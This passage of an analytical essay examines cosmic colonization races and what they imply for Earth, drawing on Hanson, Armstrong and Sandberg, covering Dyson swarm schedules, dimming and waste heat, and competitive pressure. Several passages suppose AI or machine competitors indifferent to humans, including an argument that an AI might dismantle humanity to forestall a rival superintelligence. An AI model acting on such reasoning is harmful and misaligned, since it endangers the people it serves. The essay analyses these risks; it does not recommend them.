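| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time if the payload weighs 500 tonnes, not 30 grams | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

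The times are for a swarm that devotes all its power to the launches. Once a probe arrives, it builds a swarm of its own and sends probes to nearly every star in the galaxy. At the extreme, only two steps of colonization separate the founders from all their descendants.

Selection has very little effect over two generations. Suppose two lineages start with equal numbers, and kindness reduces one lineage's new colonies by 1% in each generation. After two generations, the kinder lineage still has 49.5% of all colonies. After 361 generations, the number needed to cross the galaxy in the earlier example, it has 2.6%. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that direct launches would remove the tendency to waste resources that Hanson predicts, and would make colonization easier to control from the centre.

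Armstrong and Sandberg identify dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design. On the longest flights at 99% of light speed, they expect about one probe in 31 to survive, so they would send 40. If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, the survival rate would fall to about one in 700 trillion. They accept that this would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. Colonists would have to take shorter hops, which would produce the many generations that Hanson's model requires.

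Colonists might also choose to stop along the way, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops once every billion years to launch a successor at full speed. Stops that rare would add few generations for selection to act on. But *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) describes probes that collect thin gas as they fly and reproduce at set intervals. If such machines are possible, even a flight without stops could span many generations.

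### Winning in the first generation

Competition can also favor fast civilizations without any of them evolving to become faster. In the same 2014 model, separate civilizations appear at different places and times and expand at different speeds, and the fast ones tend to dominate the universe even if they are much rarer. This is partly because the volume a civilization fills in a given time grows with the cube of its speed, so one expanding at 0.9c fills nearly six times the volume of one expanding at 0.5c.

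If two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the richer one wins in Sandberg's analysis because it can send a slightly faster probe to every target the poorer one chooses. The poorer group may still win a few targets if it concentrates on them and the richer group doesn't notice.

The start of the race matters more when there are fewer generations. Over the thousands of stops in Hanson's race, better strategies could overtake a small early lead, but a group that is behind at launch in a two-step race has almost no chance to recover. It therefore has a strong reason to gather resources at home first.

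### How much energy the last bit of speed takes

Shulman's trillionth is the cost of carrying an extra goal. It says nothing about how much everyone, kind or not, must burn to keep up. Sandberg works this out for a group that can turn matter into energy perfectly. The group makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. Setting the available energy equal to the energy of motion gives a simple formula:

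v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that puts half its resources into probes flies them at 0.87c. Cutting that share to a tenth raises the speed to 0.995c, so the group gives up four-fifths of its probes to go about 15% faster.

Braking further increases the energy needed for high speeds, because a faster probe needs more fuel to stop and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. The next table assumes an ideal brake that turns all its fuel into light, and it ignores cosmic expansion. It gives launch energy as the mass colonists would have to convert entirely into energy for each kilogram that lands.

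| Speed | Arrival behind a light signal after a billion light-years | Mass converted for each kilogram landed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 111 million years | 5.6 kg |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 86 kg |
| 0.999c | 1 million years | 955 kg |
| 0.9999c | 100,000 years | 9,860 kg |

Each extra nine in a ship's percentage of light speed takes at least ten times as much energy as the last and saves far fewer years. A colonist without rivals would stop adding speed fairly soon. But if the first to arrive gets a whole galaxy, arriving a thousand years before a rival is worth as much as arriving a million years before, so competitors can keep using more energy to go faster even when nobody values the time saved for its own sake.

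The thin gas between the stars limits how fast competitors could send probes, because at these speeds it hits a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a metre-long rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre could go up to about 0.99995c. Large grains of dust may impose a lower limit. At a far higher speed, the faint background radiation of the universe would start producing particles around the probe. Even to reach that speed, colonists would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for 0.87c. The solar system's resources are enough for 0.87c, so Sandberg concludes that reaching high speeds would use up only a very small part of the reachable universe.

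Once everyone has reached the maximum speed, rivals can still buy more probes. Sandberg compares these to "lottery tickets" because each one is another chance to arrive first or to survive when a competitor's probe does not. Economists often model such contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In this model, two equal rivals who can afford it each spend a quarter of what the prize is worth, or half in total. With ten equal rivals, the total rises to 90%.

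This result is very different from Sandberg's because of how much chance remains at top speed. If two or three probes are almost certain to get through and the earliest launch wins, sending another million adds nothing. If most probes fail, or tiny accidents decide who lands first, every extra probe helps. Sandberg accepts that colonists might then rationally use up any amount of resources, and warns of major waste if they lose contact with one another before agreeing on good rules. Rivals who want the resources for something would all gain from a limit on the number of probes, but the Locusts would have no reason to agree to one, because they only want to expand.

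### Why weak selection is not enough for Earth

Hanson gives his scenario at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants, which leaves plenty of room for a gentler future. Multiplying the two minimums gives an expected share of only 0.25%. The true share could be much larger, since these are floors rather than best guesses, but Hanson doesn't claim that most of our descendants will live under the pressures he describes. He also assumes short hops, which Armstrong and Sandberg dispute.

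If selection is as weak as they think, a competitor that wants to spare Earth can keep that goal until it reaches the last galaxy it can. But weak selection doesn't give a competitor that goal. Error correction preserves indifference to humans as well as it preserves concern for them, and a two-step race spreads the founders' goals across the universe, whatever those goals are.

Because launches need so little energy, it is also harder to keep the wrong founders out. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a group with one ten-thousandth of a Dyson swarm's power could collect the energy for the whole fusion-braked programme in about seven years, so a small group of Locusts would not need the rest of civilization's support.

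Even the Eudaimonians could be dangerous neighbours. They plan to race first and create happy lives afterwards, which suits people who do not exist yet, but people on Earth need sunlight and a tolerable climate throughout the race. If dismantling Earth gave the Eudaimonians a useful head start, they could do it, win their share of the universe and later fill it with trillions of happy lives, while still following Shulman's strategy. To protect the people already here, they would have to exempt Earth before the first launch and accept any resulting disadvantage while the outcome of the race was still open.

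## What the race leaves behind it

Nobody would have to exempt Earth from the race if the competitors moved away, and Schmidhuber expects most of them to. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote for a 2017 conference, he predicts that some AIs will remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, but that most will care more about the opportunities for robots and software in space. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) excerpts a post in which the economics writer Noah Smith shares this hope and proposes speeding up the development of space so that humans and AIs compete less for the same resources.

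Neither writer explains why AIs that cared nothing for humans would actually go. Hanson's model offers a reason, although he did not use it to reassure people on Earth. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Influence over the future lies at the leading edge, so competitors want to be there.
2. Competitors who fall behind hurry to catch up.
3. Anyone in such a hurry ignores resources that take a long time to pay off.
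4. Earth is a resource of this kind.
5. So the competitors leave Earth alone.

None of these steps requires kindness. If the argument works, even Shulman's Locusts would pass Earth by.

### The wildfire and the sapling

Hanson compared the race to a wildfire in the cosmic commons. The fire burns the kindling, which is whatever lets a colony grow quickly, and leaves ash in the form of abandoned mines, empty colonies and wrecked seeds. It mostly spares the slow-burning trunks, such as stars and giant gas clouds, which contain enormous resources but may take too long to exploit. Occasionally it misses a sapling, which then stands in a large quiet region with few competitors.

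Hanson was trying to explain why we see no sign of colonists around other stars. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that the matter around each one intercepts less than 1% of its light, which seems odd if colonists have settled most stars and use what they find. In his model, a wave of colonists could have passed through long ago without anyone staying to build structures that collect starlight. But Hanson also wrote that nothing in the sky is puzzling if expanding civilizations almost never arise, so the unused starlight is poor evidence that a colonization race has ever left resources untouched.

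The image also fits Earth less well than it seems to. Hanson's sapling is our whole solar system, which no colonists ever reached. In a race that starts here, Earth would be in a solar system already full of competitors. The fire could hardly miss it, so Earth would have to survive as a trunk does, by burning slowly.

Saplings may be very rare in any case. Hanson proves that racers never fill every oasis if seeds cannot tell perfectly which oases are free and a colony can make only so many attempts (Result 12), but his proof doesn't establish how many stay empty. In the earlier example, a colony can launch about a trillion seeds. If none died in flight and each picked its target at random, the colony would still replace itself when only one oasis in a trillion was free. A galaxy of 100 billion stars might then have no saplings. Losses in flight would leave more of them, but Hanson doesn't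 estimate how many. When he announced the paper, he mentioned "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds" along with the lone oases.

### Who wants to be at the front

A competitor that wants to shape as much of the universe as possible has good reason to seek a place at the leading edge. Hanson argues in his 2008 chapter that the colonists at the front also determine, through whoever they leave behind, what kind of society later fills the regions they pass through.

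The chapter concedes that some colonists might be happy to lose the race because winning requires too much sacrifice. Selection removes them from the front, but they go on living elsewhere, which at the start of a race means on Earth. Smith imagines an even less ambitious competitor, an AI that rewrites its own goals until it is satisfied and has no use for more water, energy or land. Such an AI would leave Earth alone, but it wouldn't restrain other competitors.

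Even ambitious competitors may have more to gain at home than Hanson's racers do. Moravec (1992) argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as machines expand, undeveloped frontier becomes a smaller fraction of their territory, and success depends more on making better use of what they already have. Simple geometry supports him. In a settled sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years, the outermost 277 light-years (one hop in the worked example) contain 62% of the volume. At a radius of a million light-years, the same layer contains less than 0.1%.

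Moravec also estimated that if every hundred atoms in the solar system stored one bit, there would be room for 10³⁰ cities, each with a million human-scale inhabitants. By comparison, he put the number of stars in the visible universe at 10²². Nobody knows how to build anything like this, and the frontier would still have value, since two solar systems would be better than one. But the estimate suggests that a settled system could keep rewarding its owners long after Hanson's racers would have dismissed it as worthless.

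Unlike a human emigrant, a digital mind can send a copy of itself and stay home. Hanson's racers put nearly everything they own into seeds because their rivals do the same, but expansion without rivals could take very few resources. Ivliev (2026) proposes in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that mature machine civilizations would spread quietly and by choice, to insure against disaster and to preserve life and knowledge. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and one launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star system within about 100 light-years. Together, the probes would carry about as much energy as humanity now uses in six hours. Competitors who expanded this way would keep almost all their industry at home.

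### Stragglers and slow resources

A *straggler* is a colonist that has fallen behind the leading edge and is still trying to catch up. Hanson's Result 21 is that if launching seeds lowers the growth rate at an oasis, the colonists who remain there want to leave as soon as possible. He therefore expects few stragglers far behind the leading edge.

In the paper's model of an exodus, the departing seeds take machines with them but leave the remaining ore as good as it was, so growth continues at the same rate. In that case, Hanson finds that racers may leave a little capital behind on purpose. As the front recedes, each year of delay reduces a seed's value by a smaller share, so racers can gain by keeping a small stock growing for a later launch. Others may stay through bad luck, or because they are part of a machine too heavy to move, such as the seed launcher.

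Stragglers could be dangerous neighbours. The 2008 chapter describes them as gamblers who would give up a reliable middling speed for a chance at a much faster one, at the risk of a much slower one. Earlier colonists have taken the best oases, so stragglers accept poorer ones, stay longer and put more into lookouts, manoeuvring and fighting. Hanson adds that parasites and predators might live off the other colonists. Competitors that fall behind will therefore use a wider range of resources, but the case for leaving Earth alone depends on that range staying narrow.

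There is still a limit to how slow a resource racers will accept. In the equations behind Result 12, the lowest growth rate worth staying for is:

g = m × v × w / (v − w)

Here m is the lowest risk of losing a seed per light-year, v is the highest speed a seed can reach, and w is the speed of the wave. In the worked example, m is 0.1 per light-year, v is 0.5c and w is about 0.4c. This gives g = 0.2 per year, or about 22% annual growth with compounding. A resource counts as slow if machines that use it take more than three and a half years to double.

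Earth may well not be slow in this sense. The human economy has doubled about every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution, a rate well below the 22% mark, but competitors would judge the planet by how fast their own machines could grow on it. Hanson extrapolates from earlier economic transitions and suggests that another could come this century, after which the economy might double every two weeks. Machines that grew so fast on Earth would easily exceed the 22% mark, although the mark would rise if colonies everywhere grew faster.

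Some parts of a planet are also easier to use than others. Bardi notes that Earth's geology has concentrated useful minerals into rich deposits, but that gravity makes them hard to lift into space. That difficulty matters only to someone who wants to take the minerals off Earth. Earth's deep interior may well be slow to exploit, but the surface, where humans live, has ores, sunlight, power stations and finished computers, which seem much quicker to put to use.

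Competitors might also interfere with Earth for reasons other than its resources. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that dismantling humanity may be easier than protecting everything against a new rival. A racer already far away might not care, but a competitor that stayed in the solar system would still be near any rival that humans built.

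### Colonists who stop racing

In the "Staying Behind" section of the 2008 chapter, Hanson suggests that the region behind the front may not be quiet. It would contain little but wreckage and slow-burning trunks if every colonist devoted everything to the race. But a launch may leave a little of the local capital unused, and whoever remains may give up on the front and develop the place instead. Hanson calls them *stay-put colonists*. He thinks they are likely to exist, and that even a few would turn the regions far behind the front from dead and empty to "lively and full".

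A few stay-put colonists are enough to fill the region behind the front, because they multiply. Suppose they hold only one oasis in a thousand, and their numbers double every thousand years. Ten doublings turn one oasis into 1,024, so they fill the region in about 10,000 years. Starting from one oasis in a million adds another ten doublings, or 10,000 more years. The racers in the worked example need about 250,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a quiet interior might last only briefly behind the moving front.

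The race doesn't determine what these settlers value. Leaving a few colonists behind hardly slows the leaders, and selection doesn't favour one kind of stay-put colonist over another. Hanson expects their behaviour to depend on accidents in how colonists encode their preferences. Because conquest isn't worthwhile in his model, the first colonists to settle in a place could keep it indefinitely. They might be devoted gardeners, or they might want to use all the matter in a neighbouring planet.

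On the 1998 mailing list, Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that each large region with a shared ancestry would concentrate its resources on its borders, so the interiors might stay "relatively untouched". He thought this could explain why we have not seen a colonization wave. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way, and preferred his own explanation, that a wave did pass here but didn't stay.

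Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, accepted that pioneers might leave too soon to build anything visible. But he told Hanson that mutations would turn some of them into squatters, and that other squatters would follow the pioneers anyway. Leitl estimated that a single squatter could multiply across a galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and that drastic changes to a star system should be observable within 100 to 1,000 years. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it, and questioned how much such machines would mutate.

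*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) simulates how empty regions fill, which nobody in the earlier exchange had worked out. In the model, settlers stay where they land and keep sending probes to nearby systems. Once the front has passed, the settled fraction of a region rises along an S-shaped curve until the region is full. The stars' movements help by carrying settlements into gaps that the probes could not cross. Large gaps can persist if settlements eventually die out.

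Even then, an empty system may not stay untouched. Suppose each settlement sends a probe to a randomly chosen system every thousand years and dies after two thousand years on average. The settled share levels off at one half, but new settlers reach an empty system after only two thousand years on average, so people living there would need repeated luck to avoid them.

Hanson later worked with a very different picture. In the 2021 model of alien expansion mentioned earlier, Hanson and colleagues study "grabby" civilizations, which keep the regions they have changed until another grabby civilization pushes them out. They define grabby civilizations this way, so the model doesn't show how most colonists would behave. They also allow that a grabby civilization might let others arise inside its territory. A region full of industry could therefore still have room for natives, but only if its owners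 chose to leave some.

### Slower waves

Colonists could also deplete a region more than once. Hanson's 1998 paper notes that a slower wave might follow the first and live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first colonists. The slower colonists could set out from the same origin, or descend from racers whose preferences had changed. Hanson thought that predictions based on the first wave alone might still be reasonable if that wave met no others from elsewhere, and the second wave came from the same place and moved at substantially less than 79% of the first one's speed.

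The volume a wave has reached grows with the cube of its speed, so a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed has reached only about half as much space at any given time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). If the second wave is slower than that, most of the colonized universe has been reached only by the first.

This should not reassure people on Earth, because the half that both waves have reached surrounds the origin. Suppose both waves leave at the same time, the first at 0.4c and the second at 0.2c. A star 50,000 light-years away has 125,000 quiet years between the two arrivals, and a star 1,000 light-years away has 2,500. The home system has none, since the slower colonists live there before they set out.

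### Earth is where the race begins

Hanson is explicit that his results apply far from where colonization starts. In the 1998 paper he looks for a stable pattern that far out, after many generations, and in the 2008 chapter he contrasts the edge of the colonization wave with its centre, which is Earth. The race reaches a distant oasis when a seed lands there, but on Earth it would grow out of the existing economy, among the people who live here.

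| Result | At a distant oasis | In the home system |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone is a racer | Many generations of selection have removed the rest | Does not carry over: the founders have whatever goals they started with |
| Colonists launch when growth slows | They use the oasis first and then go | Carries over if the founders already want to lead |
| Racers ignore slow resources | Trunks survive | Carries over for racers, but not for their neighbours |
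| Some oases escape notice | A few saplings survive by luck | Does not carry over: everyone knows where Earth is |
| Stay-put colonists fill the region | They start from a few leftovers | Carries over, probably faster, because many competitors may never leave |
| Whoever holds an oasis can defend it | The first settlers keep it | Depends on whether humans or digital competitors control the home system |

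Economies of scale could also make the home system attractive, but the model leaves them out. Hanson assumes that colonists gain little by coordinating the development of neighbouring oases, though he admits that such economies have often helped humans well behind a frontier compete successfully with those on it. Machines spread across the asteroid belt could trade with one another in minutes or hours, whereas colonies around different stars would wait years for a reply. The centre of a race could therefore remain its richest and most crowded part for a long time.

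The results that do carry over support a narrower hope. Competitors who want to lead the race will probably leave eventually, after consuming whatever at home helps them launch, and they will not come back for slow resources. Their departure also means fewer highly driven rivals nearby. But unless some rule binds those who stay, humans would still depend on the values of whoever remained, and the race does not make those values friendly.

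In a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, Moravec described a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space, where they evolve into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In another excerpt, the machines in space outstrip those on Earth, and a sphere of them expands towards the planet. Earth would be one more place to expand into for machines that had already filled the asteroid belt, and Moravec did not think humanity would last long under these conditions.

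## Why the race would start by using up the solar system

Competitors could make Earth uninhabitable long before they ran short of asteroids, and without attacking anyone. Launching probes takes energy, and collecting it requires mines, factories and power stations. Competitors would have to build these in the solar system first, because they would have nowhere else to build. Hanson's timing results imply that a competitor who wants to lead would keep building until growth at home slows. Humans live in the same system and depend on the same Sun, so the race would begin by using up resources they need.

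*There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020), a paper on the search for alien life, also concludes that a civilization would develop its own solar system first. It takes up the astronomer Frank Drake's argument that aliens have not visited us because they are content around their own star. A civilization that needs more energy than the sunlight reaching its planet provides can collect more of its star's light. It would feel compelled to move only if a complete Dyson sphere, which captures nearly all of that light, were not enough. The paper adds that a single asteroid, Psyche, may contain a million times as much metal as humans have ever mined. Using a solar system this way would be bad for anyone living on a planet inside the sphere.

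The pessimistic argument is weakest in its assumption about how much racers would have to build. If a small power station could launch everything they wanted to send, they might leave before anyone on Earth noticed a change in sunlight.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a timetable for building their Dyson swarm from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. Most of the swarm would be mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines. Half of Mercury would provide enough material to cover a sphere around the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with mirrors half a millimetre thick.

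That is far more metal than the mirrors need. A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would take only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting struts and engines. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same work, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the conservative assumption and said the daring one is that better materials will make it unnecessary.

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg then make four more assumptions:

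- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the mine as usable power.
- A tenth of this power throws material into space. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing rock, or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The collectors power the mine, which supplies material for more collectors, which power more mining. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, and a square metre of mirror needs nearly eight kilograms of rock. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about nine kilowatts per square metre, of which 300 watts go into lifting. A square metre of mirror can therefore power the lifting of enough rock for another in less than three days. The first load takes five years to process, and in that time the same mirror can lift enough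 rock for nearly 700 more square metres.

On this schedule Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The final load takes another five years to process, so the swarm is complete in year 36. Growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes 55 doublings, or about one every eight months. After 18 years, halfway through, the collectors have roughly the area of Earth's disc, which is three billionths of their final area.

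Armstrong and Sandberg admit that later collectors would be harder to place among the many already there, and that the miners would need to cool the planet's core before they could use it. They argue that such details matter little as long as the feedback works, because exponential growth would then complete the swarm in a few cycles. They also estimate that the swarm would need less than 0.1% of the mass of all the planets. A swarm builder therefore would not need Earth's rock, and the danger to Earth comes from what the swarm does to its surroundings.

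### How the doubling time changes the schedule

Nobody knows how fast such an industry could grow. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions. It would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel so slowly. At the other extreme, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on economic growth after human-level AI, it is plausible that physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

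The time to a full swarm is 55 times the doubling time. The last column of the table shows how long the swarm takes to go from blocking 1.6% of the Sun's light to blocking all of it, which is six doublings.

| Doubling time | From one square kilometre to a full swarm | From 1.6% of the light blocked to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years (Freitas's probe) | 27,500 years | 3,000 years |
| 15 years (the human economy) | 825 years | 90 years |
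| 8 months (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 37 years | 4 years |
| 1 month | 4.6 years | 6 months |
| 2 weeks | 2.1 years | 12 weeks |

Five years is a slow processing time for factories that run themselves. If processing took one year, the swarm would double roughly every two months and be complete in about a decade. A larger starting array would help much less, since beginning with a thousand square kilometres of panels would save only ten of the 55 doublings.

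For people on Earth, the last column matters more than the total. If the doubling time were 15 years, they would have most of a lifetime to respond after the first measurable dimming. If it were two weeks, Earth would be dark before a government could finish a six-month study of the problem.

### Earth goes dark at the end

The next table shows how a swarm at Mercury's distance would affect Earth if its owners spread the mirrors evenly, left no gap for sunlight to reach the planet, and doubled the swarm every eight months.

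| Year of construction | Sunlight blocked | Cooling if no heat from the swarm reaches Earth | Cooling if two-thirds of the blocked power arrives as heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.1 K | less than 0.1 K |
| 31 (Mercury is gone) | 0.6% | 0.4 K | 0.1 K |
| 32 | 1.6% | 1 K | 0.4 K |
| 34 | 12.5% | 9 K | 3 K |
| 35 | 35% | 30 K | 9 K |
| 36 | 100% | the oceans freeze, and later the air | 28 K |

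The last column accounts for the heat a swarm gives off. If only a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, the engines radiate the other two-thirds as infrared, and some of this would reach Earth. How much of the useful third also reached Earth would depend on where the owners used it. The table gives the temperatures at which Earth would eventually settle, again leaving out the effects of clouds and ice. Because the oceans store a great deal of heat, Earth would take time to cool to them.

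Plants would die even in the warmer case, because infrared does not drive photosynthesis. People might survive on a planet 28 kelvin colder than today if they had power stations and indoor farms, but the forests, fisheries and almost all agriculture would be gone.

The timing would also make it hard to intervene. When the last rock left Mercury, Earth would have lost only about half a percent of its sunlight, which people would not notice without instruments. The material that would block nearly all the rest would already be in space, in the factories. Closing the mines then would achieve nothing, so opponents of the swarm would have to stop the factories.

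Moving the swarm beyond Earth's orbit would not solve the problem, because the swarm would then trap heat. Peters arrived at the 4% swarm described earlier after considering how much material the solar system offers. A shortage of silicon might therefore stop a swarm of solar cells from growing further, but not a swarm of metal mirrors. Unchecked, a swarm that doubled every eight months would grow from 4% to 100% in about three years.

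### Heat and debris

Earth might overheat before it went dark. If machines can copy themselves on Mercury, they can presumably do so on Earth too, where mines, ports and power lines already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological progress would bring, considers fusion plants that produce half as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. Their waste heat would warm the planet by about 25 kelvin, far more than the worst forecasts of warming from greenhouse gases.

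This would be more than 4,000 times as much power as humanity uses today, but it is only twelve doublings away. Industry would get there in eight years if it doubled every eight months, and in less than six months if it doubled every two weeks. Competitors who grew on Earth before moving into space could therefore ruin the climate even without putting mirrors in orbit.

The mining would also leave an enormous amount of waste. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the half of Mercury that does not become mirrors weighs more than twice as much as the Moon. Some of it becomes engines and solar cells, and the builders may throw the rest away. Armstrong and Sandberg do not say where it would go. The builders could leave it in a stable heap or a narrow ring near Mercury's old orbit, but they might not bother if they were in a hurry.

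Collisions could break up the working parts of the swarm as well. *Ground to Dust* estimates that in a full swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance, the average element would last about two months before its first collision. But fragments from the earliest collisions would destroy the rest, so the whole swarm would break up in about two days.

A single builder would arrange the orbits to prevent this. Rivals would find it harder, because one owner's collectors could cross the path of another's even if each owner steered its own perfectly. The expected time to a collision is inversely proportional to the share of the sky that the swarm covers. If several owners covered 1% of the sky between them without coordinating, the average collector at Earth's distance from the Sun would last about 16 years before a collision. An owner who planned to leave within ten years might accept that risk,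 though people on Earth would then have to deal with the fragments.

### Why rivals would hurry

We can think of the competition for the long-term future as having three stages. First, competitors try to gain control of Earth, probably through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody succeeds, they compete for the solar system, where the main prize is the Sun's energy. They compete for the galaxy only if nobody wins the solar system either. On this account, the second stage matters far more than the third, because whoever controls the Sun's energy can decide who leaves the solar system.

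Suppose one group skips the second stage and sends a probe to the nearest star, while its rival starts a swarm at home. Without a swarm, the first group would have to use rockets or push the probe with lasers near Earth. If the rival came to dominate the home system, it could block the lasers before the probe reached full speed. If the probe needed a laser beam to brake, the rival could cut off that beam later, and the probe would fly past its target. Even if the probe arrived, it would start building decades after the rival, which might by then have enough power to launch probes to thousands of stars.

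This suggests that the most ambitious competitors would fight for the solar system before anything else, with Earth in the middle. But the example assumes that the emigrants leave with almost no power of their own. A group that built a small swarm first could launch at high speed and have much less to fear from what happened at home afterwards.

#### A small head start

Exponential growth makes an early start valuable. If two builders follow Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule and one begins a year earlier, the leader always has 2.8 times as many collectors as the follower. If both mine Mercury until nothing is left, the leader ends up with about three-quarters of it.

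The value of a head start depends on how many doublings it contains rather than how many months it lasts. If industry doubles every two weeks, a one-month lead gives an advantage of 4.5 to one, and a one-year lead gives 67 million to one. In the second case, the leader might have a complete swarm when the follower had less than one square kilometre for every 60 million square kilometres of the leader's.

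Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between the size of the leader's economy and its rival's stays the same. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the ratio increases. In a toy example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an economy with a head start is about 20 times as large as its rival at one point and about 150 times as large one unit of time later. The paper also warns that the leaders could put huge solar farms in places that nobody owns, such as the high seas or space, and that latecomers would struggle to dislodge them even if the law was unclear.

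A latecomer can catch up by starting with more equipment, but the amount needed rises quickly with the delay. A latecomer starting four years behind a rival who began with one square kilometre of panels would need 64 square kilometres to draw level. After ten years, it would need nearly 33,000. All of this equipment would have to come from Earth or from whatever the latecomer already owned in space.

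Builders growing at these rates would also be reluctant to pause. A competitor that stopped for a year while governments discussed Earth's sunlight would fall behind those that carried on by a factor of 2.8. With a two-week doubling time, even a month of talks would put it far behind. A pause that bound everyone would leave their relative positions unchanged, but each builder would have to trust the others to observe it.

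There are good reasons to doubt that one builder would take everything. Any rival that understood the arithmetic and had the right technology would want to start growing at once, rather than watch for a year. Forethought finds it fairly convincing that laggards can keep up by copying the leader's inventions. It is also unsure whether grabbing resources in space is winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of the world economy could get more than 90% of the solar system. If it isn't, space would let an already dominant country keep its position but would not give that position to a country that lacked it. This is mixed news for Earth, because several evenly matched builders would be under more pressure to hurry than one with a comfortable lead.

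#### Building in someone else's light

A collector close to the Sun shades whatever is behind it, including other people's collectors. A builder who loses light this way can respond by building even closer, which shades the first builder. Rivals would keep moving inward until the extra power no longer justified the effort of removing the heat, or until their machines melted. A black iron sheet that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides reaches its melting point about five million kilometres from the Sun, roughly a twelfth of Mercury's distance, though mirrors could go closer.

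The contest would bring darkness to Earth sooner. A sphere with one-twelfth the radius has less than 1% of the area, so builders could enclose the Sun with that much less material, about seven doublings earlier. At eight months per doubling, they would finish nearly five years sooner. Owners of the outer collectors would at least share Earth's interest in stopping the innermost builder, but only until they managed to build closer to the Sun themselves.

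### Doubts about the schedule

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate energy carefully in their timetable but treat the factories rather casually. They assume that processing takes five years whether the load is a few thousand tonnes or a large part of a planet. This works only if the number of refineries, robots and computers grows as fast as the number of mirrors. A shortage of one ingredient, such as a metal for the computers or a propellant for the tugs, could slow everything down. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that builders could mine elsewhere for anything Mercury lacked, which would add to the demands on the rest of the solar system.

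A swarm closer to present engineering would grow much more slowly. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes one around Mars that could match Earth's 2019 power consumption of 18.35 terawatts within fifty years of starting construction. It would need more than 5.5 billion satellites, built on the Martian surface and launched by electromagnetic accelerators. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would exceed that power level in about a decade and finish with seven trillion times as much power as Earth used in 2019. Nearly all of the difference comes from machines building more machines without human help.

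Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth. Much of the other equipment is also missing, and the small, poorly funded teams working on space mining and power beaming work mostly separately. Radiation and the difficulty of sending power across planetary distances could add delays. These obstacles mainly affect when construction could begin. The number of doublings needed would be the same whether the first self-copying machines were running in space in 2040 or in 2140.

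The account is less convincing on secrecy. A first builder might hide for a while by posing as an asteroid-mining company, working on the far side of the Sun, or keeping thin collectors edge-on to Earth. But developing the technology quickly would probably take a programme larger than Apollo, and nobody could run one unnoticed. The swarm would also become too large to hide. After 27 of the 55 doublings, it would have the area of Earth's disc. Rivals would then have 18 years to react on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, or 13 months if the swarm doubled every two weeks.

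Another objection is that competitors might decide the contest on Earth before expanding into space. Industry's power use on Earth could double 13 more times before it matched the power the planet receives in sunlight. If growth speeds up as economies get larger, one country could outgrow the rest before anyone built much in space. A weaker country might then turn to space early because it could not win on Earth. Either way, people on Earth would have little reason for comfort, since twelve of those doublings would be enough to warm the planet by about 25 kelvin.

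### When a small swarm is enough

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is that dismantling all of Mercury just to power the launches would take more energy than the probes would carry. By Armstrong and Sandberg's own figures, fusion-braked probes sent to every reachable galaxy would need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy, while pulling Mercury apart against its gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules.

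If growth is smooth, such a racer finishes soonest by building until the launches would take about eleven and a half months. Doubling the swarm takes eight months and halves the time needed to collect energy for the launches. If the launches would take ten years, another doubling saves five years. If they would take one year, it saves only six months, which is less than the eight months spent building.

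A full swarm could power the fusion-braked launches in six hours, so a swarm that needs eleven and a half months is only 0.07% complete. This ignores material still being processed when the racer stops. Earth would have cooled by about 0.05 kelvin. The racer would finish around year 30, six years before a rival who completed the swarm first could launch anything. Hanson's rule that colonists stay until growth slows would not apply, because his colonists always gain range by making more seeds, while this racer has already reached every target.

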